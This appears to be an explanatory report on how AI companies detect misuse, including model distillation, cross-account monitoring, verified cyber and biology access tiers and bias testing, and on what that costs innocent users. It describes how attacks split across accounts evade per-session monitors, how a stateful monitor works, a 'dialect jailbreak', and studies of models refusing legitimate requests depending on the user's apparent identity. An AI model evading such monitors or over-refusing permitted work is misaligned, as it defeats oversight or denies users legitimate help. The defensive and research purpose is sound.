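The Moonshot case is harder for a conduct detector in another way. According to Anthropic, Moonshot silently forwarded its own customers' requests to Claude, presented Claude's answers as its own model's, and saved at least some of the exchanges for training. Because real customers wrote these requests, they would not have shown the repetition and narrow focus of the February campaigns. SenseTime, another of the seven companies, bought records of conversations with Claude from data vendors, and the people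 who typed those conversations had no part in the copying.

In such cases the provider has to find the intermediary, so links between accounts matter more than anything in the prompts. Banning the intermediary will also cut off people who did nothing wrong and may not have known which model they were using.

Companies have moved towards banning whole networks of accounts. 新智元's *大规模封号来了！OpenAI开打反蒸馏战* (2026) reports that OpenAI has been removing entire groups of linked accounts, from thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. AIAIAI.FYI's *Chinese AI firms target Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and Neon for distillation* (2026), citing The Information, reports that Google DeepMind was banning suspicious accounts in December and preparing further measures. The number of bans doesn't show how many were correct, and a single mistaken link between accounts matters more when a company removes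 every connected account.

### A monitor that compares conversations across accounts

Investigators found many of these campaigns only after millions of exchanges. Brown and colleagues tested whether software could detect an attack spread over several accounts while it was still under way.

They first built such an attack, in which a weaker model directed the work and gave small tasks to GPT-5.2, a stronger model, in separate sessions that did not reveal the overall aim. On a set of difficult computer-security exercises, the weaker model solved none by itself and between 37% and 40% with this help. At modest error rates, an ordinary monitor, which examines one session at a time, caught the attack only about 20% of the time, but it caught essentially every attack that kept all its steps in one session.

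Their alternative is a stateful monitor, meaning one that keeps a record of earlier traffic. It handles each new request as follows:

1. A language model gives the request a suspicion score between 0 and 1.
2. Another model converts the conversation so far into an embedding, a list of numbers that comes out similar for texts with similar meanings.
3. The system compares the embedding with the average of each existing cluster of conversations. It adds the conversation to the nearest cluster, or starts a new one if none is close enough.
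4. If the request is suspicious, or if related conversations from other accounts have built up enough evidence, a language model reads the most suspicious of them together and decides whether to block the request.

The system measures the evidence in a cluster by adding up its highest scores. If the limit were 1.5, for example, four conversations that each scored 0.4 could trigger a joint check, although none would have prompted one alone. Comparing a request with cluster averages is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. The extra delay was negligible for about 99% of requests.

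Brown and colleagues mixed the attacks into harmless conversations, most of which were records of AI programming agents at work. They measured how many attacks each monitor caught and how many harmless conversations it interrupted.

| Harmless conversations for each harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 10 | Stateful | 81.1% to 87.2% | 2.35% to 3.09% |
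| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Stateful | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85.0% | 9.01% |
| 100 | Stateful | 85.0% | 4.30% |

To catch 85% of attacks in the larger stream, the stateful monitor interrupted fewer than half as many harmless conversations as the ordinary one. It was also quicker, but an attack counted as caught if the monitor blocked any one of its requests, which could happen after much of the damage was done.

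The false positive rates are still far too high for a flag that leads straight to a ban. Among 272 harmful and 27,200 harmless conversations, a false positive rate of 1.47% means that the monitor interrupts about 400 harmless ones. Even if it had caught all 272 harmful conversations, only 40% of those it interrupted would have been harmful. If one conversation in 100,000 were part of an attack, the monitor would interrupt well over a thousand harmless conversations for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues found that the monitor's advantage shrinks as harmless traffic grows. On a large service, it would be better used to select conversations for closer review.

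Accounts can also look similar for innocent reasons. Brown and colleagues counted any attempt at the security exercises as misuse to make their test realistic, but they did not suggest that companies should refuse such exercises. In real use, thirty students working on the same exercise for a course could look much like one attacker with thirty accounts, and the monitor would need some way to identify them as a class.

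Six testers then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor. In one version, ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory for too long and caused many false alarms, so the team changed how the system selects its evidence. The monitor also unexpectedly caught ordinary attempts to get around a model's safeguards, because people who make them tend to reuse variations of the same prompt even when they change accounts.

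Any monitor of this kind has less to work with when the conduct is spread over accounts that nothing visibly connects.

### The cost in privacy and access

Learning more about who holds the accounts would help, but it creates a dilemma for a company that wants to judge users only by their conduct. A service that accepts anonymous payment and discards network addresses will struggle to recognise 5,000 accounts as one operation. Requiring a passport, a phone number and a registered device from everyone would make this much easier, but the service would then hold a file linking each person's name to whatever they had asked about their health, marriage or government. It would also turn away people who have no valid papers or who share a phone.

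Demands for identity documents may burden honest users more than determined misusers. Uren reports that intermediaries in the Chinese market supply forged documents and sometimes recruit real people to pass identity checks in person. A laboratory can pay for that service, while a refugee without a passport probably can't. Anthropic spares most customers by asking for documents only after it detects signs of activity such as resale or use from an unsupported country. But an innocent person who is asked for documents and can't produce them still loses the account.

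Looking closely at conduct also intrudes on people's privacy. When Anthropic investigated the traffic that Chinese companies had sent to Claude, it found names, email addresses and company data belonging to hundreds of those companies' users, and some of the conversations contained working passwords. Most of these users had probably never agreed to share any of it with Anthropic. The published report describes several of them, including an engineer at a Chinese state-owned company, though not by name.

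NSA, CISA and FBI advise AI companies to compare activity across model providers and cloud platforms, since laboratories spread their traffic over several of them. A provider that sees only a small part of a campaign may have no other way to recognise it. But if companies share conclusions about users as well as technical evidence, one company's mistake could get an innocent person banned by all of them, much as de-risking left some charities with no bank willing to take them.

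A company can ease the conflict by checking whether two accounts have the same operator without identifying that operator. A payment processor can supply the same meaningless code whenever someone uses the same card, so software can match accounts without showing staff a card number or a name. The company can wait to match accounts until conduct has raised a suspicion, and delete the codes that proved irrelevant. Clustering by content, as in the stateful monitor, doesn't require names, but it does require storing and comparing the conversations of many innocent people. The codes offer only partial protection, because somebody still holds the billing records and could connect a code to a name if a court ordered it.

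## Using verified roles when the same request can be defence or attack

Even a complete record of what a user did can leave out whether they had permission to do it. A penetration tester breaks into computer systems because their owner has hired her to find the weak points. She scans a server, finds a flaw and writes an exploit, which is code that uses the flaw to get in. An intruder takes the same steps in the same order. Unlike the intruder, the tester has a contract, but it seldom appears in the prompts.

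OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to find vulnerabilities in "my code". The user may want to fix the code or to attack its real owner. A company that knows only the request has to help both users or refuse both. With verified access, the company can ask users to prove who they are and what work they do.

### How a proved role changes the odds

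Suppose 10,000 users ask for a working exploit and 100 of them are attackers. The company invites everyone to prove that they do security work. Sixty percent of the honest users succeed, and 2% of the attackers also succeed because they have a stolen identity or a real job in the field.

| | Honest users | Attackers | Attackers' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified | 5,940 | 2 | 0.03% |
| Not verified | 3,960 | 98 | 2.4% |

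Attackers are one-thirtieth as likely as other users to be verified (2% versus 60%), so verification lowers the odds that a user is an attacker from 1:99 to 1:2,970.

Verification also makes unverified users look more suspicious. The attackers' share of that group rises from 1% to 2.4%, even though those users' behaviour hasn't changed. If the company improved the process until 90% of honest users passed, attackers would make up 9% of unverified users. The honest users still unverified would mostly be those with the weakest paperwork.

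Even so, using a trait to clear a user is easier to defend than using one to flag her. When the trait is used in her favour, she has chosen to disclose it, so she knows the company is using it. A job in penetration testing also explains why somebody would want an exploit, whereas foreign nationality, the US government's basis for excluding people from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, has no bearing on why somebody makes a request. And if the company fails to recognise a real tester, it treats her like any stranger, but it treats a user flagged for her birthplace worse than that.

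The value of that last advantage depends on how the company treats unverified users. If it refuses them all, a tester who can't prove her job loses the tool just as she would if the company had accused her of wrongdoing. The company can limit the damage by treating a lack of verification as missing information, since many honest users never apply. Their unverified status may justify withholding an exploit, but not reading their other conversations.

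### OpenAI's Daybreak programme

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber, now called Daybreak, as a pilot in February 2026 and expanded it in April to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) argues for objective criteria such as identity checks, on the grounds that the company should not "centrally decide who gets to defend themselves".

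OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* shows how the response to the same prompt changed with the user's access level. The prompt asked for an exploit for a published flaw in web software. Without verified access, GPT-5.5 either flagged the chat or offered safer help, such as a scanner for affected versions. With verified access, it wrote the exploit and a vulnerable server to try it on, which defenders can use to check a repair. It declined the next prompt, which asked it to test the exploit on a live website whose ownership OpenAI couldn't see. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for a small group of defenders, wrote a program to do that.

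Daybreak now has two tiers above standard access. Blue is for defensive work such as analysing malware, and Red is for advanced testing. Individuals can apply only for Blue and must be at least 18. Before starting the identity check, they must have a paid plan, turn on stronger account security and register a physical security key, a small device used to sign in. OpenAI may still refuse the application, and a user who later removes the key can lose access. The security requirements make sense because a thief who takes over a verified account also gets the trust that goes with it.

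Approved users may still get the usual refusals. In the app for Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, the model refuses as usual until the user switches Daybreak on. On GPT-6.2 Astra, the company's flagship model, reduced refusals require Red, which is only for organisations. An independent researcher who has passed every check open to her therefore gets the same refusals from Astra as an unverified user.

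OpenAI also considers how much an applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more widely, which measures usefulness rather than risk. A volunteer who looks after a village clinic's computers may be as trustworthy as a bank's security team but has less to offer the wider field. This criterion is hard to reconcile with the objective ones OpenAI promised in April.

The programme can affect people who have never heard of it. When OpenAI flagged a chat with GPT-5.5, its warning suggested that the user rephrase the request or apply for access, so OpenAI can hardly treat rephrasing as suspicious. Vaughan (2026), in *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, describes a stronger response in Codex, where OpenAI's software sent flagged requests to GPT-5.2, a model less skilled in cybersecurity. After repeated flags, it could send all of the account's requests there until the user resolved the flags through Trusted Access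 or the restriction expired. Vaughan also cites dozens of reports of false positives from programmers. A programmer restricted because of the classifier's mistakes had to prove her identity or wait before she could again use the model she was paying for.

### Anthropic's Fable and Mythos

Anthropic reserves Mythos, the less restricted version of Fable, for people and organisations it has vetted. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, anyone can use Fable 5.1 to look for software vulnerabilities, but a request to write an exploit or run a penetration test goes to one of the company's Opus models.

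Security workers apply through Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, which has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Typical work | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target time for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense | Analysing malware, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team | Authorised penetration tests, writing exploits | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
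| Specialized | Testing critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Applicants for the Red Team tier have to prove much more than their identity. A testing firm can submit an industry accreditation or a recent credit for finding a publicly catalogued flaw. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a recent test report, statement of work or client reference. Most of this is evidence of what the applicants have done, which is far more informative than their nationality would be. But the requirements favour established firms, because two excellent testers with a new firm might have to wait until it is a year old to qualify.

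An applicant's country can also count against it. In an October version of the programme's rules, Anthropic said it might refuse an organisation for reasons including its legal environment and the risk that somebody could divert the capabilities or compel access to them. Anthropic was also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. The reasoning is similar to that for its ownership rule, since a clean record doesn't protect a firm from a government order. But Anthropic did not name the countries or say how much weight it gives each factor, so a rejected firm may not know whether better evidence would help.

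Some defenders can use Mythos without proving a role. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the risk is much lower if users receive only a finished product, such as a patch. Anthropic's Claude Security tool scans a customer's code with Mythos and returns the flaws it finds with suggested repairs, but the customer can't ask Mythos for an exploit. At launch, only Enterprise customers could use the tool. This approach suits routine repairs and avoids many difficult judgements about people, but it doesn't help a researcher who needs to write exploits.

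### Verified access in biology

Biology programmes depend even more on institutions. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is a form for organisations, which must prove their identity and show that the research fits their mission. They must also put someone in charge of watching for insider threats and report suspected misuse within 24 hours. The vaccine researcher with the failing virus experiment could probably meet these conditions, but only if her employer applied, which rules out a biologist between jobs.

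Access also depends on country. Eligible organisations worldwide have been able to request GPT-Rosalind, OpenAI's specialised biology model, since September 2026. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes a separate plan for academic laboratories, but only at US universities. A university laboratory in Nairobi would have to go through an organisation with a business agreement. Anthropic developed its Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government, and only US organisations had access to Mythos 5.1 when it came out. Anthropic said it was working to include others.

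OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* acknowledges that the company's standard safeguards can cause "high friction" for some researchers with beneficial aims. That friction is easier to justify in biology than in cybersecurity, because an epidemic can't be undone, while a company can often fix a software flaw within days.

### How DNA companies check orders and customers

Companies that make DNA to order from customers' genetic sequences have combined these two kinds of evidence for much longer. Since 2010, US government guidance has asked them to compare orders with the genes of dangerous pathogens and toxins, and to check who the customer is. If an order raises concern, the company asks what the DNA is for and looks for evidence that the customer does such work.

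Checking the order can catch a dangerous gene no matter who orders it, even a professor at a famous university. But it can miss a sequence that the customer has disguised or split into pieces. In a test published in 2024, the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues at MIT used these methods to order fragments of the 1918 influenza virus, and 36 of 38 companies shipped them.

Checking the customer can catch a false name or an invented company even when the order looks harmless. In 2006, a Guardian journalist ordered a piece of smallpox DNA using a made-up company name, a mobile number and a free email address, and a British supplier sent it to a home in London. The piece was only 78 letters long, so a company that compared stretches of 200 letters, as the 2010 guidance recommended, could easily have missed it. A basic check on the customer would have exposed the false company, but it would not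 stop a scientist at a real laboratory who planned to misuse the order.

Customer checks are designed to treat some types of institution differently. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has required its members to supply the genes of regulated pathogens only to government laboratories, universities, nonprofit research organisations and companies that can show they do legitimate research. This excludes competent biologists who work alone. It is harder to establish whether customers in some countries also face more refusals, because DNA companies generally don't publish refusals by country. The risk is plausible, since a reviewer in Boston can confirm a well-known American university in a minute but may struggle with a new institute whose website is in Portuguese.

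AI companies have copied the useful part of this arrangement by asking most users to prove their role only when their work is risky. Their first check is less reliable, though, because they often have to guess from a few sentences what a user wants to do, while a DNA company can compare an order with a known gene.

### Honest users whom verification fails

Some honest people fail an identity check before anyone considers their work. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* requires an original, physical government document from a supported country. OpenAI accepts passports, driving licences and residence permits, but not student cards, scans or digital licences. Daybreak is also unavailable in some regions, and even a skilled seventeen-year-old who finds security flaws for rewards can't join.

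Users who had passed the check have also lost access. In 2026, OpenAI corrected what it called a technical issue in its verification process and removed access from the individual Blue accounts affected. It admitted its error and apologised. But affected users, including honest ones, had to apply again with no guarantee of approval, and support staff could not overrule the result. OpenAI's help pages give neither the cause nor the number of accounts. Since the company withdrew approvals, the fault may have let some people through without a proper check.

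In *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem*, a discussion on OpenAI's user forum, users reported problems with verified access. One user had been verified for almost two months when a cybersecurity task triggered a flag. He could not verify again and cancelled his subscription. Another objected when support staff asked for screen recordings that would contain highly sensitive information. It is unclear from these complaints how common the problem was, and OpenAI replied that the symptoms could have different causes.

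At first, OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed check. It now allows a retry if the verification software offers one, but support staff still can't explain the result. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cyber programme reapply after seven days, which gives them time to find better evidence.

Independent researchers have the most to lose because both companies confine them to the lowest tier for cybersecurity, although people who work alone find many of the flaws that software companies later repair. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the two companies as a new centre of power because they help decide which defenders get the most advanced tools. A researcher whom both refuse may have no equally good alternative. The companies could admit individuals to higher tiers based on their published work. Anthropic already accepts research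 or conference talks as evidence from red teams inside organisations.

### Why companies keep watching verified users

A verified identity does not prove good conduct. A real penetration tester may decide to attack a former employer, or a thief may get into her account. Both companies therefore still monitor verified users and forbid some activities at every level. Anthropic's forbidden activities include extortion, denial-of-service attacks and any request with a stated malicious purpose.

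Verification does change which conduct is suspicious. Nearly every penetration tester asks for exploits, so among verified testers such a request has a likelihood ratio close to one. But asking for a ransom note or trying to break into a system without permission is as suspicious from a tester as from anyone else. Suppose half of the verified attackers and 0.1% of the honest verified users try to break into a system without permission. In the earlier example, the company would flag one attacker and about six honest users, some of whom might have mistyped an address. The flag would be precise enough to justify a closer look, but not an automatic ban.

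Using this signal requires knowing what the user is allowed to test. Anthropic requires in-house red teams to confirm that a person with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* advises customers who build AI agents to compare each sensitive action with the approved scope before the agent carries it out. The customer is better placed to do this because OpenAI sees the prompts but usually not the contract.

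Monitoring also requires the company to keep records. According to *Claude Mythos 5.2*, Anthropic keeps data from Mythos models for 30 days by default, though some organisations are exempt. A firm that tests a hospital's network may therefore have to let Anthropic store a description of the hospital's weaknesses, which the hospital may not allow. Anthropic plans to let eligible organisations keep the data in cloud storage they control, where software can still check it for misuse.

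One user's conduct can also cause colleagues to lose access. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily cut off an entire organisation from its most capable cybersecurity models. An organisation can reduce this risk by attaching a separate code to each user's requests, which lets OpenAI restrict only the person responsible, after human review and warnings. Without those codes, one employee's attack or one false alarm could leave a whole security team without these models for up to seven days, unless OpenAI support restores access sooner.

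## Testing whether models and classifiers react to who the user seems to be

A company can leave nationality, race and language out of its rules and still profile its users without intending to, because a model or classifier may have learned to treat signs of identity as signs of risk. If the people who prepared the training data labelled one group's ordinary speech as hostile, the software learns to do the same. A model might then refuse to help the vaccine researcher whose virus experiment is failing because she mentioned that she trained in Tehran.

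### The matched-prompt test

A matched-prompt test is the usual way to check whether a system reacts to who the user seems to be. The tester keeps the request fixed, changes only the user's stated or implied identity, and compares how often the system refuses or flags each version. Any difference in those rates can't come from one group asking riskier questions.

Suppose a tester sends a model 1,000 legitimate but borderline cybersecurity questions, once with the words "I live in Toronto" and once with "I live in Tehran".

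| | Refused for Tehran | Answered for Tehran |
|---|---|---|
| **Refused for Toronto** | 60 | 20 |
| **Answered for Toronto** | 45 | 875 |

The model refuses 8% of the questions when they come from Toronto and 10.5% when they come from Tehran. Only the 65 questions with different outcomes help to show whether the city mattered. The model refuses 45 of these only from Tehran and 20 only from Toronto. If the city didn't matter, the split should be about even, and chance would produce one at least this uneven only about three times in a thousand (McNemar's test). With 100 questions, the split might be 5 to 2, and chance would produce one at least that uneven almost half the time.

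Tests that can't use paired cases need large samples. Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, calculated that if the normal error rate is 10%, a test needs about 200 cases per group to have an 80% chance of detecting one group whose rate is 10 points higher. For a 5-point difference, it needs about 800. Comparing many groups also exaggerates the gap between the best and the worst. If ten groups each have 100 cases and a true error rate of 10%, that gap will average 9.2 points by chance.

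### Stated identity and dialect

Haq and Saldías (2026), in *Dialect vs Demographics*, ran a matched-prompt test on two small open-weight models, Google's Gemma-3-12B and Alibaba's Qwen-3-VL-8B. They gave the models the openings of 2,219 Wikipedia sentences about gender, race, religion and politics, and asked them to complete each one in a single sentence.

In three versions, the user introduced himself as a Black, White or Singaporean man who worked as a sales executive. In the other three, the user did not introduce himself, and the instruction was written in African American Vernacular English (AAVE), Singaporean English (Singlish) or standard English. The models produced over 24,000 responses. Qwen never refused, so the results on refusals come only from Gemma.

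| How the user came across | Gemma's refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Said he was Black | 28.9% |
| Said he was White | 20.7% |
| Said he was Singaporean | 18.8% |
| Instruction in AAVE | 5.4% |
| Standard English, no introduction | 4.5% |
| Instruction in Singlish | 0.8% |

After adjusting for differences between prompts, Haq and Saldías estimated that users' chance of refusal rose by 7.5 percentage points when they said they were Black rather than White. Using a statistical model, they also estimated that refusals were close to zero for the dialect prompts. They concluded that stated identity triggers safety filters while dialect bypasses them, which they called a "dialect jailbreak".

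The raw rates support the finding about stated identity much better than the one about dialect. The introductions differed by a single word, and with about 2,200 prompts for each, a gap of eight points is far too large to be chance. But Gemma refused slightly more often for AAVE than for standard English without an introduction. Most of the apparent benefit of dialect therefore comes from leaving out the introduction, since including one raised refusals even for the White user. Singlish lowered the rate, but the study used only one Singlish instruction, so its wording may be responsible.

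Only 38 of these 1,743 refusals were outright, and the user who said he was White received the most of them. In nearly all the others, Gemma avoided the task, for instance by asking for the full prompt, which is understandable when the prompt is half a sentence. A Black user who has to ask twice still gets worse service, but the result is weak evidence that Gemma treated him as dangerous.

The dialect was also artificial. Haq and Saldías drafted it with help from a language model and checked it against linguistic descriptions, without involving native speakers. The AAVE instruction began "Yo, I'ma need some help wif this", but the sentence to complete stayed in standard English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) introduced a collection of real African American English with matching standard versions, which could be used for a more natural test. The six open-weight models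 in that study favoured standard English even when the user wrote in African American English.

Few people state their race before asking a question, but a chatbot with memory may store it from an earlier conversation. Haq and Saldías warn that a user could then keep getting worse service without mentioning their race again.

### Tests that vary somebody else's identity

Research on biased refusals often concerns the people a request is about, so it provides little evidence of how a model treats its users. For *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, Khorramrouz and Levy (2025) wrote 800 templates for harmful requests, such as one for an essay on why a group should not hold important jobs. They filled each template with 41 groups in turn and sent the results to GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 70B. The models refused more often when the target was Mexicans, Jews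 or Muslims than when it was Americans, Canadians or Taoists.

The safeguards therefore protected some groups from abuse better than others. The prompts gave no information about who was asking, so the result doesn't show that a Mexican user would get more refusals than a Canadian one.

The same caution applies to images. *VISTA* (2026) reports that one model, Qwen2-VL, refused questions about 51% of the Asian people pictured and 35% of the Black people. Four of the six models tested hardly ever refused.

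### Older models and what has changed since

Earlier studies did vary the user. Li, Chen and Saphra (2024), in *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans*, sent GPT-3.5 more than 225,000 requests, most of them after a short introduction from an invented user. When users asked for forbidden information, such as how people cheat on tests, the model refused women more often than men and Asian Americans more often than other ethnic groups. It also refused younger users more often than older ones, though with minors it tended to change the subject gently instead of giving a standard refusal.

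The user's politics had a larger effect. GPT-3.5 refused 76% of conservative-leaning requests from liberal users but 44% of those from conservative users, and the pattern reversed for liberal-leaning requests. The model also appeared to infer a user's politics from their favourite American football team.

Some of the demographic differences may have come from the particular introductions used. Each identity had only five, and when Li and colleagues compared two sets written for the same ethnic group, refusals of requests for forbidden information differed significantly. Testers should therefore use many differently worded introductions for each identity.

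In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3-8B multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions, with short biographies of the people asking. Claude refused almost 11% of the questions when the biography described a less educated, non-native speaker of English, compared with 3.6% when there was no biography. In a pattern closer to security profiling, it also refused to answer questions on topics including nuclear power and weapons for less educated users from Iran or Russia, although it answered the same questions for others.

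Claude gave a reason other than suspicion in some refusals, telling the user that the question seemed too technical for someone with their life experience. The other two models showed no comparable rise in refusals. Highly educated Chinese users got more accurate answers from Claude than users without a biography did.

Later models aren't consistently better than earlier ones. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked 16 open-weight models to judge texts as, for example, a Black or Muslim person would. On requests to rate offensiveness, refusals fell from 87% in Llama 2-13B to 0.1% in Llama 3.2-3B, but rose from almost nothing in Google's first Gemma models to 13% in Gemma 2-9B. The choice of model and task affected refusals more than the identity named in the prompt did.

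Those prompts asked the model to predict someone's opinion, so the identity was again not the user's. Still, the variation is consistent with Haq and Saldías's later finding that Gemma 3 refused often and Qwen 3 never did. A company can't assume that a newer model has lost a bias, or that another company's test applies to its own model. None of these studies covers the leading models of late 2026.

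### Dialect in classifiers

Classifiers that only sort text can have the same problem. As Sabadin and colleagues recount, Sap and colleagues found in 2019 that models trained on popular hate-speech datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets by African Americans offensive. The bias came partly from the people who labelled the data, who became significantly less likely to call a tweet offensive when they were told its likely dialect.

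In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) applied the matched-prompt method to filters for image generators. They used a language model to translate 4,616 prompts from standard American English into five other varieties of English. One open-source filter wrongly flagged 16% of the harmless prompts in standard English, 32% in African American Vernacular English and 44% in Chicano English. The rate hardly changed for Indian English and fell for Jamaican English.

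To test whether the filter was reacting to any unfamiliar text, Kim and colleagues added random typing errors to the standard prompts until they were as far from the originals as the dialect versions were, as measured with a separate language model. The errors barely changed the false positive rate, so the filter was responding to something specific in the dialects.

OpenAI's Moderation API, which other companies use to screen text, flagged almost no harmless prompts in any variety of English. But it caught only 30% of the harmful prompts in standard English, and 4.6 percentage points fewer in Jamaican English.

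Testing only for false positives can therefore make a bad classifier look fair. Sabadin and colleagues ran five open systems on hate-speech tests in eleven languages. One of them, Qwen3Guard-Gen-8B, wrongly flagged 20% of the harmless messages in Hindi written with Latin letters, its lowest rate for any language. Yet it missed 77% of the hateful messages without slurs or swearing in that Hindi, compared with 9% in English. It flagged little because it understood little. (The model's makers designed it to screen requests to chatbots, so hate speech was outside its main task.)

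Slightly more varied training data may be enough to fix this problem. When Kim and colleagues retrained the image filter on standard English alone, its false positive rates for the dialects and standard English differed by an average of 11 points. The difference almost disappeared when 1% of the training data was in the dialects. However, the training and test prompts came from the same machine translations, so the filter might need more examples to handle real users' writing.

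### When a stated identity should matter

A model should sometimes adjust its answer to what users say about themselves. Someone who asks which vaccinations she needs for a trip home to Lagos should get a different answer from someone travelling to Oslo. A matched-prompt test for bias should therefore use requests where the user's identity shouldn't affect the answer, such as a request for help configuring a firewall.

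A user's age can properly affect what the model allows, since a company may have an age rule. Adults gain little by pretending to be 13, so a user who says she is 13 is more believable than one who claims to be 30 to get around a restriction.

A claimed profession is usually weak evidence, because it would give the user more access and is easy to invent. Suppose half of honest security workers mention their job when they ask for an exploit, and 40% of attackers claim to have such a job. If attackers make up 1% of the people asking, they still make up 0.8% of those who claim the job, a much smaller change than a verified role can produce.

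Models can also respond to such claims by refusing legitimate requests more often. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) studied 2,390 prompts, all legitimate, from a competition in which American students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three older models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, together refused 21.8% of the prompts that mentioned the competition or the student's defensive role, and 11.6% of the rest. Among prompts with words such as "exploit" or "payload", the refusal rate was 50% with such a claim and 28.7% without one.

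The students chose when to explain themselves, and they may have done so mostly for sensitive requests. To separate the effect of the claim from that of the task, Campbell and colleagues rewrote the refused prompts without the claim, and the refusal rate for the same set of tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that fall may be chance, since retrying only refused prompts can't increase the number of refusals. But the fall suggests that the claim itself caused some of the refusals.

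Campbell and colleagues suggest that models may have learned to distrust such claims because attackers often make them. If attackers do make them more often than honest users, the claims are statistical evidence of misuse. Acting on that evidence would still be a poor policy, because it would penalise honest defenders for explaining their work, while attackers could simply stop making the claim. It would be better for a model to ignore an unproved claim about the user's job when deciding whether to allow a dangerous request, though it can use the claim to decide how technical an answer should be.

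### The classifiers nobody outside has tested

None of these studies tests the classifiers that OpenAI and Anthropic use to find cyberattacks, weapons work or large-scale copying. The closest are tests of commercial moderation services. Kim and colleagues ran one with matched prompts. Another, *Watching the AI Watchdogs* (Achara and Chhabra, 2025), compared four services and found that OpenAI's was the least even in how it treated comments about different groups. But the comments differed from group to group, so those about some groups may have been more abusive. As in the work on selective refusals, the groups were also the subjects of the text, not its authors.

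Outsiders would struggle to run a better test. They can see when a model refuses or when the provider switches them to a weaker one, but not when a classifier adds to an account's risk score. Sending thousands of borderline questions about malware could also get their accounts banned.

The companies could run these tests themselves. They would need borderline requests, because a classifier that wrongly flags one in 10,000 ordinary requests would produce too few flags to compare groups. They could also compare the classifier's scores, which can reveal a difference even when no request crosses the threshold for flagging. For account-level systems, they could create pairs of test accounts that send the same requests but have different time zones, languages or names.

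A classifier could pass a matched-prompt test perfectly and still have one kind of unfairness that the test can't detect. For example, a classifier that flags every request to polish clumsy English would pass, because it treats that request the same way whoever sends it. Only an audit of flags on real accounts would show how many fall on non-native speakers.

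## Matching the consequence to the strength of the evidence

The harm from a mistaken flag depends on what the company does next. A non-native speaker whose request for better English sets off a fraud classifier might get a slightly more guarded reply, or lose her account and everything stored in it.

### What each response costs an innocent user

AI companies can respond in many ways, listed here roughly from the mildest to the most severe.

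| Response | What an innocent user loses | Whether she can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| More cautious answer | Some useful detail | Usually, by explaining or looking elsewhere |
| Blocked answer or weaker model | Time, and sometimes the whole task | Often, by waiting or applying for access |
| Chat interrupted to offer a crisis line | Her train of thought, perhaps some trust | Mostly, by carrying on afterwards |
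| Human review | Privacy, usually without her knowledge | No, because a stranger has read the conversation |
| Restricted functions until she proves her identity | Tools she pays for, or control of her documents | Only if she has the right documents |
| Ban | Her account and stored work | Sometimes, on appeal |
| Message to a parent | A confidence | No |
| Police referral | Possibly her liberty, after an armed visit | Hardly ever |

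People don't all rank these consequences in the same order of severity. A teenager who has told a chatbot something he hides from his family may dread a message to his parents more than a ban. OpenAI says it sends parents such messages only in rare cases, when its software and reviewers detect possible signs of acute distress, and that it doesn't show parents the conversations.

### A rule for when to act

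A company can work out how sure it needs to be before it takes any of these steps. Let p be the probability that a flagged user is engaged in misuse, C the cost of acting against an innocent user, and B the harm the company avoids by acting against a guilty one. Acting is worthwhile on average when the expected benefit is larger than the expected cost:

p × B > (1 − p) × C

Adding p × C to both sides gives p × (C + B) > C, and therefore

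p > C / (C + B)

If the company knows nothing about a user except that she was flagged, p is the precision of the flag.

Suppose the vaccine researcher with the failing virus experiment loses an hour when her question goes to a weaker model. Suppose also that denying a real weapon-maker a good answer avoids harm equivalent to 10,000 such hours on average, because a few of those projects might otherwise succeed. The threshold for switching models is then a 1 in 10,001 chance, or about 0.01%, that a flagged user is dangerous, so the company should switch even if only one flagged user in 5,000 (0.02%) is dangerous.

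A ban for suspected copying of a model requires much stronger evidence. If the company bans an innocent start-up, the staff might lose 400 hours of work. Banning a real copyist who has thousands of spare accounts might prevent harm worth only 100 hours, because the copying would soon resume. The threshold for a ban is therefore 400/500, or 80%. The conduct signal in the ten-million-account example, with a precision of 7.4%, would easily justify the weaker model in the first case but not the ban in the second. It would also justify twenty minutes of a reviewer's time, and the reviewer might find enough evidence for a ban.

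C and B should each count only the effects a response has beyond those of the next milder one. If a stricter refusal setting already stops an attacker from getting an exploit, banning him prevents little further harm.

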